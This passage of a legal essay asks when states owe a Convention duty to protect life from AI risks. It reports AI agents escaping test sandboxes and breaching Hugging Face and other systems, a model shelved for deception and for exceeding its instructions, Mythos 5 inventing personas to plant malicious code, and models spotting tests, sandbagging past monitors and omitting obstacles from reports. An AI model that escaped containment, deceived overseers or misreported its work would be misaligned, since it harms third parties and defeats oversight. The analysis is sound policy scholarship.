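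A claimant's best evidence would be a repeat of the trial that used a current model with its normal safeguards on and found a clear difference between the groups. If a state's own institute had run the repeat, the government could hardly deny that it knew of the risk.

### A fault found and fixed before release

Current models have more protection than those of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, has two layers of biological safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters block requests the model might otherwise answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the layers separately. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually exact record of who knew what and when.

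SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. With the filters off, an early version of the model scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, where experts average about 22%. More worryingly, the early version refused only 2.1% of a set of requests for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all such requests, even without filters.

SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated model refused every request even with the filters off. Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so SecureBio never saw this weakness under the protections that ordinary users would have.

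Suppose OpenAI had released the early version anyway, and a Convention state's public institute had tested it. Officials would have known that a specific version had a specific defect, and that the developer could repair it in about a week. Their position would have been close to that of the Turkish authorities, who had read about the methane and could have installed a gas-extraction system. The government's best defence would be the outer filters. As long as they blocked everything, the faulty inner layer would endanger nobody, and a court would probably want evidence that someone could get past the filters.

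Such evidence could plausibly emerge. SecureBio points out that users may find ways to bypass filters, and that a developer may switch them off for approved customers. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.2 was easier to trick into answering than its predecessor and made the model refuse more high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, judges that this only partly fixed the problem.

However, SecureBio is a private organisation, and governments do not automatically learn what it tells OpenAI. It published its findings on 2 December, two weeks after the release and nearly four weeks after it received the updated version. Officials who relied on that publication would have learned of the fault only after the danger had passed.

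### Computer attacks

In 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for computer attacks. It had come to that view only the night before. By the release in September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the level, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

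This finding is firmer than the biological one because testers watched the model carry out attacks. On one set of tasks, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in working attacks, and OpenAI then began reporting them to the software's maintainers. For a browser flaw to lead to a death, somebody, or the model itself, would have to attack a hospital or a similar target, and the damage would have to reach a patient. A claimant would therefore struggle most to show that the model's ability would lead to a death, whereas in biology that path is short and the main doubt is whether the model has the ability.

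The British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, though the institute did not test whether it would. On 28 September the institute reported that in simulations Astra had attacked software projects without permission, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The United Kingdom owes the duty as a party to the Convention, and these findings give it official knowledge about a specific system. That knowledge still falls short of the *Osman* test, because the findings concern attacks on software and not a danger to anyone's life.

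### Why a large expected loss may not count

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 0.1% a year, and the release of a model raises it to 0.3%. The expected number of deaths rises from 10 a year (0.001 × 10,000) to 30, so the release causes an average of 20 extra deaths a year. Yet the extra chance of an attack in any one month is only about 0.017% (0.2% divided by 12).

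Suppose the police learn of a named man who has a 10% chance of killing one particular person this week, which amounts to 0.1 expected deaths. Even over a single week, the release carries about 0.38 expected deaths, nearly four times as many. But the man is 2,600 times more likely to kill somebody that week than the release is to cause an attack.

A minister deciding where to spend money should probably care more about the first comparison, but judges applying *Osman* look at the second. They consider how likely a death is and how soon it may come, and the test gives no extra weight to a danger that would kill thousands. A 10% chance within days is plainly "real" and "immediate", while a 0.017% chance in a month is hard to distinguish from the remote or fanciful risks that the test excludes.

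The man's target is also easy to identify. In an imaginary country of 60 million people, 20 extra expected deaths a year raise each resident's annual risk of death by one in three million, while the target has a one in ten chance of being killed this week. The police can warn or guard the target, or arrest the man if they have grounds. Officials couldn't tell from the figures alone what to do about the model. They would first have to find out which safeguard was weak.

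A claimant could cite *Öneryıldız*, where the Court did not need a date for the explosion, but in that case an explosion became more likely the longer officials waited. In the invented example, even the full 0.3% a year gives only about a 3% chance of an attack in ten years. Twenty expected deaths a year are a very good reason to pass a law, so this risk falls under the framework duty.

The claimant would have less trouble proving causation. If an attack happened in the first year, the chance that it would not have happened without the release is, on the simplest assumptions, two in three (0.2 out of 0.3). That easily meets the "real prospect" standard from *Kotilainen*. The risk itself would be harder to establish, because judges must assess it as it looked before anyone died.

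In practice, nobody can supply the 0.1% or the 0.3%. Turning a capability test score into the yearly probability of an attack requires guessing how many people want to carry one out, how competent they are and what else would stop them. Evidence about a specific person would bring the first case much closer to the second, while better tests alone would not. For example, if a developer's records showed one user getting past the filters and starting to gather materials, officials would have somebody to look for and a reason to hurry.

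### Two models held back in September 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

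The public learned little more than that. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, noted that OpenAI had not explained what it meant by a model staying within its authority. He thought the flaws could pose serious risks, especially if the model had access to people's data and accounts. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but conceded that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

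Baronchelli's concession would defeat a claim under the operational duty. A reader can't tell from a description such as "high levels of deception" what the model did, how often, or whether anyone could have died as a result. His comparison with a car that has faulty brakes is useful for a different argument, a complaint about the framework. Regulators have decided in advance what brakes must do, so nobody waits for a probability before keeping such a car off the road. No comparable standard exists for an AI agent.

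OpenAI seems to have made the decision alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls it "seemingly unilateral" and mentions no government that took part or received the results. He objects that no company should make such decisions, given the money at stake and the chance that a competitor will be less careful. A US order had taken two Claude models offline in June, so governments had some power to intervene. But if no official saw the results for GPT-6.1 Astra, a claimant would have to argue that some authority should have asked for them.

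OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while trying to correct the faults. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, is a safety report on another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

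Leaving out an obstacle may be much less serious than whatever OpenAI saw in GPT-6.1 Astra. A claimant could not simply assume that the September finding applies to the November model, even if the two models share a base. But the finding would give an authority good reason to ask what had changed.

On 30 September, Google announced that it would for now release its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to a limited set of users, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

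Argon was thus in the hands of outsiders, while the public had no access to GPT-6.1 Astra. That makes Argon the better candidate for a present danger, at least in theory. The danger is also easier to manage, because Google can identify the users, and an authority with the power to ask could find out who they were and what they were allowed to do. But "safety concerns" is too vague to support a claim that officials knew of a risk to life. Officials would have to have learned which ability or behaviour could kill someone, and how.

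### How credible must a finding be?

The Court has accepted evidence short of certainty, such as one experts' report in *Öneryıldız* and a few letters in *Budayeva*. In both cases, competent people had examined the hazard and explained what was wrong. A test result from a developer or a public institute could meet that standard, but AI tests have weaknesses that inspecting the rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız* did not.

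Models can spot flaws in a test. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some interim versions of a model had worked out from a variable name in the test software how many correct answers to look for. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, and Mowshowitz worries that such models may deliberately underperform. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform deliberately, the monitors did not catch it. A government that cited a model's clean test record in its defence would have to explain why that record should be believed.

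OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But the company cautions that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. Britain's AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent, and it had limited time for the tests it ran.

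Gaps like these would not trigger the operational duty on their own, because a court could not easily find that officials knew a risk was real if they knew only that incomplete tests had not ruled it out. The same would be true if an outside evaluator found a developer's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was low.

But incomplete tests give officials a reason to look further. Suppose a European regulator knew that a developer's published results left gaps, had the power to demand the unpublished ones, and did nothing. If the unpublished results pointed to a serious danger, a court could find that reasonable enquiries would have revealed it, as the Court did in the British child abuse case. The same argument would apply to an authority that ignored employees who had seen such results and raised similar doubts.

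### Does withholding a model end the danger?

For biological weapons, keeping the model unreleased very nearly removes the immediate risk. The danger behind the High threshold is that a model helps a novice, which cannot happen if only the developer's staff can use it. If a company discovered such an ability and kept the model to itself, a court would probably conclude that the risk was not immediate and that the company had already taken the most obvious protective step.

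The same step does much less about the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions can do so wherever it is given work, including inside the company. Jain acknowledged this when she said development had to be safe whether a model was "in the company" or shipped to users.

OpenAI already takes sensible precautions with internal use, which acknowledges that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, tests that a model must pass before employees may use it, and a period of restricted use before wider access. It paused work that did not comply. OpenAI had also halted a large training run, and restarted it on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place.

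Jackson argues that OpenAI's record gives little reason to trust it. He cites repeated failures to secure models internally, which led to several incidents where the company's agents targeted outside organisations. In one, agents accessed Australian government medical data, and OpenAI apparently did not tell officials for weeks. If he is right, a model can endanger outsiders without being released, and the authorities may not learn of it until weeks later.

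Someone could also steal a withheld model, and the company would have no control over the stolen copy. OpenAI encrypts its saved versions of Astra and restricts access to them partly for this reason. A claim that someone might steal a withheld model would be only another forecast. A known flaw in the company's security would make the risk real, and an intrusion under way would make it immediate even on the strictest reading of the word.

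Withholding a model from release can end one danger and leave another in place, and the company can reverse the decision. A state that relied on that decision would be in a stronger position if it had asked whether staff were still using the model, what the model could reach from inside the company's network, and who would be told if it got out.

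## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal tests of how well its models could break into computer systems. AI agents in those tests got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were looking for material that would help them pass the tests.

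OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, played a smaller part. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving notes for one another and using the internet without permission |
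| 27 June | An alert leads staff to one of the hacking tests, and the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal OpenAI service. Staff find that agents had gained control of it and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents get onto the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
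| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again and concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to the Institute for Law & AI's analysis *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company counted more than 17,000 recorded actions and found no tampering with its public models. The company did not yet know which model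 had attacked it.

The police therefore heard about the break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI when OpenAI got in touch, according to the Reuters account in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before it told the public (Foo, 2026). If so, the Commission heard within about a day of OpenAI's discovery.

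Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public account of the warning signs in May and June therefore depends largely on OpenAI, which concedes that some of those signs could have led it to respond sooner.

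### Applying the six questions

If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both been in a Convention state, a claim under the operational duty would still have failed on the second question, because the agents took data, code and credentials but threatened nobody's life. The other five questions show what else would have been missing even if lives had been at stake.

The authorities learned of the intrusion only after it had ended, and it took four more days before anyone could tell them whose agents had done it. It is less clear whether they ought to have known sooner. By 5 July OpenAI had most of the warning signs, and a regulator with the power to demand security alerts could have had them too. But OpenAI's staff had investigated those alerts and let the tests continue, and the managers in charge of incident response did not realise what the agents' notes meant. A court would probably hesitate to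 say that a regulator should have understood more than the company did.

The agents attacked an actual company, which is much better evidence of a real risk than a test score. It establishes a risk of further break-ins, though not of deaths. The intrusion was also immediate, by any definition, while it lasted. But by the time officials knew about it, Hugging Face had removed the agents, and by 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work using that family of research models. OpenAI found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

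It is harder to say who was at risk. The agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold the answers to their test, so the task seems to have determined the target. In May, an agent that needed a file from a protein database had looked for it on Hugging Face. An agent that needed patient records might similarly search a hospital's systems. This is speculation, but investigators can try to work out who could be in danger by asking what the agents were trying to find.

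OpenAI took the most obvious protective step, stopping the test, soon after it connected the test to the attack. A government could not have ordered this any earlier, because between 13 and 20 July nobody knew which company to send the order to. In that week, only the victim, Hugging Face, could have been protected. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack data, so it used an open-weight model instead. A state that responded to such an attack by demanding stricter filters would need to exempt the people defending against it.

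### From a break-in to a death

The attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood-testing laboratories for London hospitals, shows how a computer intrusion can contribute to a death. In June 2024 criminals encrypted the company's files, which made its systems unusable. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. The trusts could no longer match donated blood to patients, so they used O-type blood, which is safe for everyone. This contributed to a national shortage.

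One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital's trust found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to the death, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025). Satter and Vicens of Reuters report that there were other causes, which the trust did not identify. The trust confirmed all this only a year after the attack. HSJ, the health service magazine that broke the story, described a much wider review of harm across hospitals, family doctors and mental health services, so there may have been other cases.

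For that death to happen, the attackers had to reach and disable a system that patients' care depended on. The hospital also had to lack a quick substitute. It had one for matched blood, but apparently not for this patient's test. And the patient had to be ill enough for the delay to matter.

Hugging Face treats no patients, and OpenAI's agents copied things there instead of shutting them down. Their aims differed from those of the criminals who attacked Synnovis, who needed to cause disruption to demand a ransom. But an agent can disrupt a service without aiming to, as happened on 4 July, when OpenAI's agents made so many requests to an internal service that it stopped working. If a laboratory's computers had failed in the same way, the effect on patients could have been much like that of the Synnovis attack.

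If an agent searching for a file had entered the network of a laboratory like Synnovis and the laboratory had stopped issuing test results, health officials who learned of this would know of a danger to life that was already under way and that threatened an identifiable group, the patients waiting for urgent results. They could send samples to another laboratory and warn the wards without knowing whose agent it was. This is probably the clearest way an incident like the one at Hugging Face could meet the whole test.

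A claimant would still have to show a risk to life, and most disruption doesn't kill. The attack on Synnovis affected thousands of appointments, and the authorities have publicly linked one death to it. Officials could reasonably treat a break-in at a hospital's payroll office as an ordinary crime. The danger becomes serious when the intruder affects something that urgent care needs within hours. Causation might be easier to prove afterwards than the risk beforehand, because under *Kotilainen* it may be enough that faster action had a real prospect of changing the outcome, even if the delay was only one of several causes.

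### What officials have known since July

After 21 July, no government that follows the news could say that an AI agent breaking out of a test was unforeseeable. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, published a notice saying it was aware of the incident. The Court would accept such a notice as evidence of knowledge, but what exactly the government knew would remain an open question.

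The research model itself could hardly pose a real and immediate risk to life now, because OpenAI stopped using it on 25 July, encrypted it and moved the copies into restricted storage. The danger that officials know about has largely gone, unless someone steals the weights or OpenAI brings the model back. GPT-5.6 Sol remained available to the public, but with safeguards that the test versions lacked, and OpenAI believes the monitoring it uses for public products would have caught the agents' behaviour. The July incident is therefore weak evidence about the public version.

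The case that the July incident gave warning about later models is somewhat stronger. On 19 July a different research model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI stresses that this model and Astra were trained differently in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour. A regulator could not have concluded from this that Astra would do the same, but would have had good reason to ask before Astra's release in September. The simulated attacks that Britain's AI Security Institute reported that month are better evidence on that question than anything from July.

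The strongest argument is that officials have been warned about how developers test their models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta later said that its models had also attacked real systems before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In August OpenAI (2026) added that two outside organisations had seen its models go beyond the limits of their tests. The models came from different companies and had different training, but in each incident someone was testing a very capable model before or outside normal use, and the controls around the test failed. In at least some cases, safeguards had been turned down.

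A test setup is also easier to compare with a rubbish tip than a model is. It has an operator and a location, inspectors can examine it, and the remedy may be as simple as cutting off a network connection. But unlike the Turkish authorities, who had left the tip as it was, OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems, removed the service that the agents had exploited, and initially blocked all outgoing connections from that research environment. Anyone complaining about an accident in 2027 would need to show that officials knew of a weakness in the new setup, or that they had never checked whether the repairs worked.

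The record of abuse in *Kurt*, to which a claimant might also compare the run of incidents, did not indicate a lethal attack on the children. A series of break-ins in which nobody was hurt likewise does not indicate a danger to life. It might do so if one of the break-ins had interrupted medical care, even briefly and without casualties.

### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

Developers' reporting duties partly determine how much European governments should know about the next incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its legal category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and "as appropriate" to national authorities, according to the text in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under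 the EU AI Act*.

OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice that specifies how to report an incident. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says developers must explain what happened, what harm it caused and how they are responding. They have two to fifteen days to report, depending on severity. The limit for a cybersecurity breach is five days, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within sixty days of resolving the incident. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

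It is uncertain whether any of this covered the Hugging Face incident. LawAI explains that the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only harm to property seems to fit, and "property" here appears to mean physical objects. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as a medical device, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

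The Commission reads the duty more widely. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model", and give cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights as examples. They also mention a model copying itself out, which suggests that they cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. LawAI finds this reading convincing because the duty is meant to tell regulators about dangers they can't see for themselves. It is surely the more sensible reading, though the guidelines don't bind the courts.

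Another dispute is whether the reporting rules cover unreleased models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. LawAI thinks the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol strengthens the argument for a duty to report, since OpenAI released that model on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face. On that view, a report triggered by Sol would also have to describe the research model. If the research model had acted alone, the argument would be much weaker.

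OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, so the uncertainty made no difference that time. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages. State laws in the United States may require even less. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report in California, New York and Illinois involve actual harm. For those kinds, officials learn of a danger to life after somebody has been hurt, which is too late to fulfil a duty to prevent the first death.

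A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI later reported it to the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The victim of an incident may notice it sooner than the developer. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) points out that an organisation's duties to report a breach are the same whether or not a human was behind it. A hospital whose systems were breached might therefore alert the authorities well before the developer did.

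Even a prompt report can go to the wrong place, as an incident in Australia showed. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that on 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed files, some of them not public, on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in mid-August, while reviewing older tests because of the Hugging Face incident, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), staff read the email the next day, but the Australian Signals Directorate did not hear of the incident until 15 September. The agent may not have hacked anything, since the site's own code directed visitors to a page that required no login, according to *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026).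 But if the agent had interfered with a system that hospitals rely on, a twelve-week delay in telling the government could have led to deaths.

The AI Office is an EU body, and the EU is not a party to the Convention. So a claimant suing a member state would have to show either that the information reached a national authority or that the authority should have asked the AI Office for it.

### When the state runs the test

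The next such incident occurred at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that was testing whether agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

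In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. A maintainer spotted the problem and refused. This behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, although it admits that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

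AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, with the developers' filters against computer attacks switched off, so no agent had to escape. If someone had died, a court would have had to consider the British state's own actions as well as whether it had protected people from others. The court might also have applied Lord Phillips's lower threshold for the state's own planned actions instead of the *Osman* threshold. A test that a public body designs and runs looks like planned action, even if the body did not plan what the agent did.

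The government would struggle to argue that it was unaware of the risk, because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face incident four days before the first of the unsanctioned actions. There would also be a strong case for shifting the burden of proof, since AISI held the records of every run. AISI says that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

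Better precautions would not have been an impossible burden either. AISI already restricted network access in all its other kinds of test. Extending those restrictions to this one would have been about as modest a measure as the gas-extraction system in Istanbul, although AISI wanted open access so that it could measure what a capable human attacker could do with the model.

The case lacks a danger to life. Open-source code can end up in the systems of anyone who uses it, possibly including a hospital, but nothing AISI has published suggests that this project was part of any medical system. The claim would work only if it was, the maintainer had accepted the code, and the code could have shut something down. The state would then have started a chain of events like the one at Synnovis.

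The incident is weaker evidence about the state's duty to protect people from Mythos 5 when others use it. AISI cautions that the versions it tested are not on sale, that it saw only a few events, and that it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It also can't be sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, but in others it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

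A court would probably be reluctant to punish a public institute for finding the kind of danger it was set up to find, especially one that stopped the test within an hour and published its own mistakes. But the framework duty requires supervision of dangerous activities, including the state's own. AISI has said it intends to work with METR on an independent review, and is introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring. If it ran another test with open internet access and without those precautions, it could no longer say that it had not expected agents to target real people.

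## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and a user the company had flagged

The incidents at Hugging Face and AISI killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then shot dead five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The attack injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

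Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT after its monitoring flagged conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police. This is the AI case most similar to *Osman*, where the police had a series of warnings about one dangerous man, but here only OpenAI had the warning.

### What OpenAI accepts

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

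Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The apology is not an admission that the law required OpenAI to alert them.

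The shooter's own messages matter most, and OpenAI has tried to keep them confidential. It refused to give the conversations to the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). By early December, a US federal judge had ordered their release with most of the redactions removed.

### What the lawsuits allege

Victims' families filed seven suits in federal court in California in April. Survivors filed 30 more in September, and the province and the local school district have also sued. There were 41 suits by November, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

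The plaintiffs' main complaint is that OpenAI did not alert the police. They allege that its system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that the safety team recommended going to the police, and that company leaders vetoed this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)). They also say that two of the reviewers believed she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm. British Columbia argues that "one telephone call" to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. The families also allege that GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model she used, reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them or directing her to real help.

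No court has tested these allegations. The province's claim that Altman and other leaders overruled their staff relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral, so the dispute is mostly about how strongly the reviewers pressed for one and who turned them down. The September suits name Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, as the person in charge of that decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

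On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. It argued that it had no duty to warn anyone, and that conversations with a chatbot deserve the same free speech protection as books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argued that ChatGPT had played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

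OpenAI had earlier argued that courts in British Columbia should hear the cases because they involved local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. A judge in Strasbourg would also ask about the public bodies responsible for these areas.

### Applying the six questions

Life was plainly at stake, and the danger came from one identifiable person. If this had happened in a Convention state, it probably would not have mattered whether she had named the school or a victim, because *Ribcheva* extended the duty to people nobody can identify in advance.

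It is harder to say whether the risk was real in June 2025 until the conversations are public. If two trained reviewers did think the threat credible at the time, that would be good evidence that doesn't depend on hindsight. OpenAI has since said that it would refer the same account to the police today, but this is weaker evidence because the company has loosened its criteria for referral.

Eight months is a long time under the strict reading of "immediate". A court that followed *Hasani* would look for some sign of danger shortly before the attack, and the second account is the only place it might find one. On Lord Dyson's "present and continuing" reading, the June conversations might be enough if nothing had since reduced the danger.

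The claim is weakest on knowledge, because the police did not know about the account. But Mother Jones (2026) reports that they had been aware of other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar, and a Strasbourg case would probably depend on exactly what that behaviour was. If the police already had serious grounds for concern, the claimant might not need OpenAI's records.

The police could have interviewed her and asked about weapons. She took two guns from her home on the day of the attack, according to a press report republished by Edelson, the law firm leading the families' cases. Officers who visited might therefore have found guns they could remove, depending on who owned them and what Canadian law allowed. *Kotilainen* would then be a better precedent than *Osman*, because the Finnish police were required to act on doubts about a gun owner even without foreseeing a massacre.

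Even if OpenAI had called the police, a claim under the operational duty could have failed, as the Osmans' did. But a call would have let officers combine what OpenAI had seen with what they already knew.

### When a state ought to know what a company knows

A company's knowledge does not count as the state's, so a claimant relying on the operational duty would have to show that an authority should have found out what the company knew. If the police had been investigating Van Rootselaar and could lawfully have requested her chat records, a court might say that reasonable enquiries would have revealed the ban. Without an investigation, no officer had a reason to ask a chatbot company about her, one of its hundreds of millions of users. The answer would also change if the law required companies to report such users to an agency and the agency did not read the reports.

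Otherwise the claimant would have to challenge the law itself, arguing that a state breaches the framework duty if it lets companies monitor for planned killings without requiring them to report what they find. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, cite the case to argue that Canada should immediately bring chatbots under a revised law on online harms. Tim Marple, who used to work on detecting threats at OpenAI, wants mandatory reporting.

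This argument would probably fail for a death in early 2026. In *Kotilainen*, the Court did not fault Finland for lacking a nationwide system for its own police to share a warning about the killer, so it would be odd to demand more of a private company in another country. The claimant would also have to prove that a reporting law would have covered this account. If parliament had copied OpenAI's threshold of "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI could have made the same decision.

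The argument gets stronger with each later case, because governments now know that companies hold this kind of information. The problem also affects Europe. In a later article, Mother Jones (2026) lists a stabbing by a teenager at a school in Finland among the attacks whose perpetrators allegedly used ChatGPT. EU law already includes a partial reporting rule. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. It is less clear whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosted content.

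"Credible and imminent" is very close to the "real and immediate" threshold in *Osman*. A company that reports only at that level is waiting until the police would already be obliged to act, and it is judging the danger from the conversations alone. The police can check whether the user has a gun at home or whether officers have visited before, but the company can't. A sensible reporting rule would therefore set a lower threshold than *Osman* does.

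### Rules adopted since the shooting

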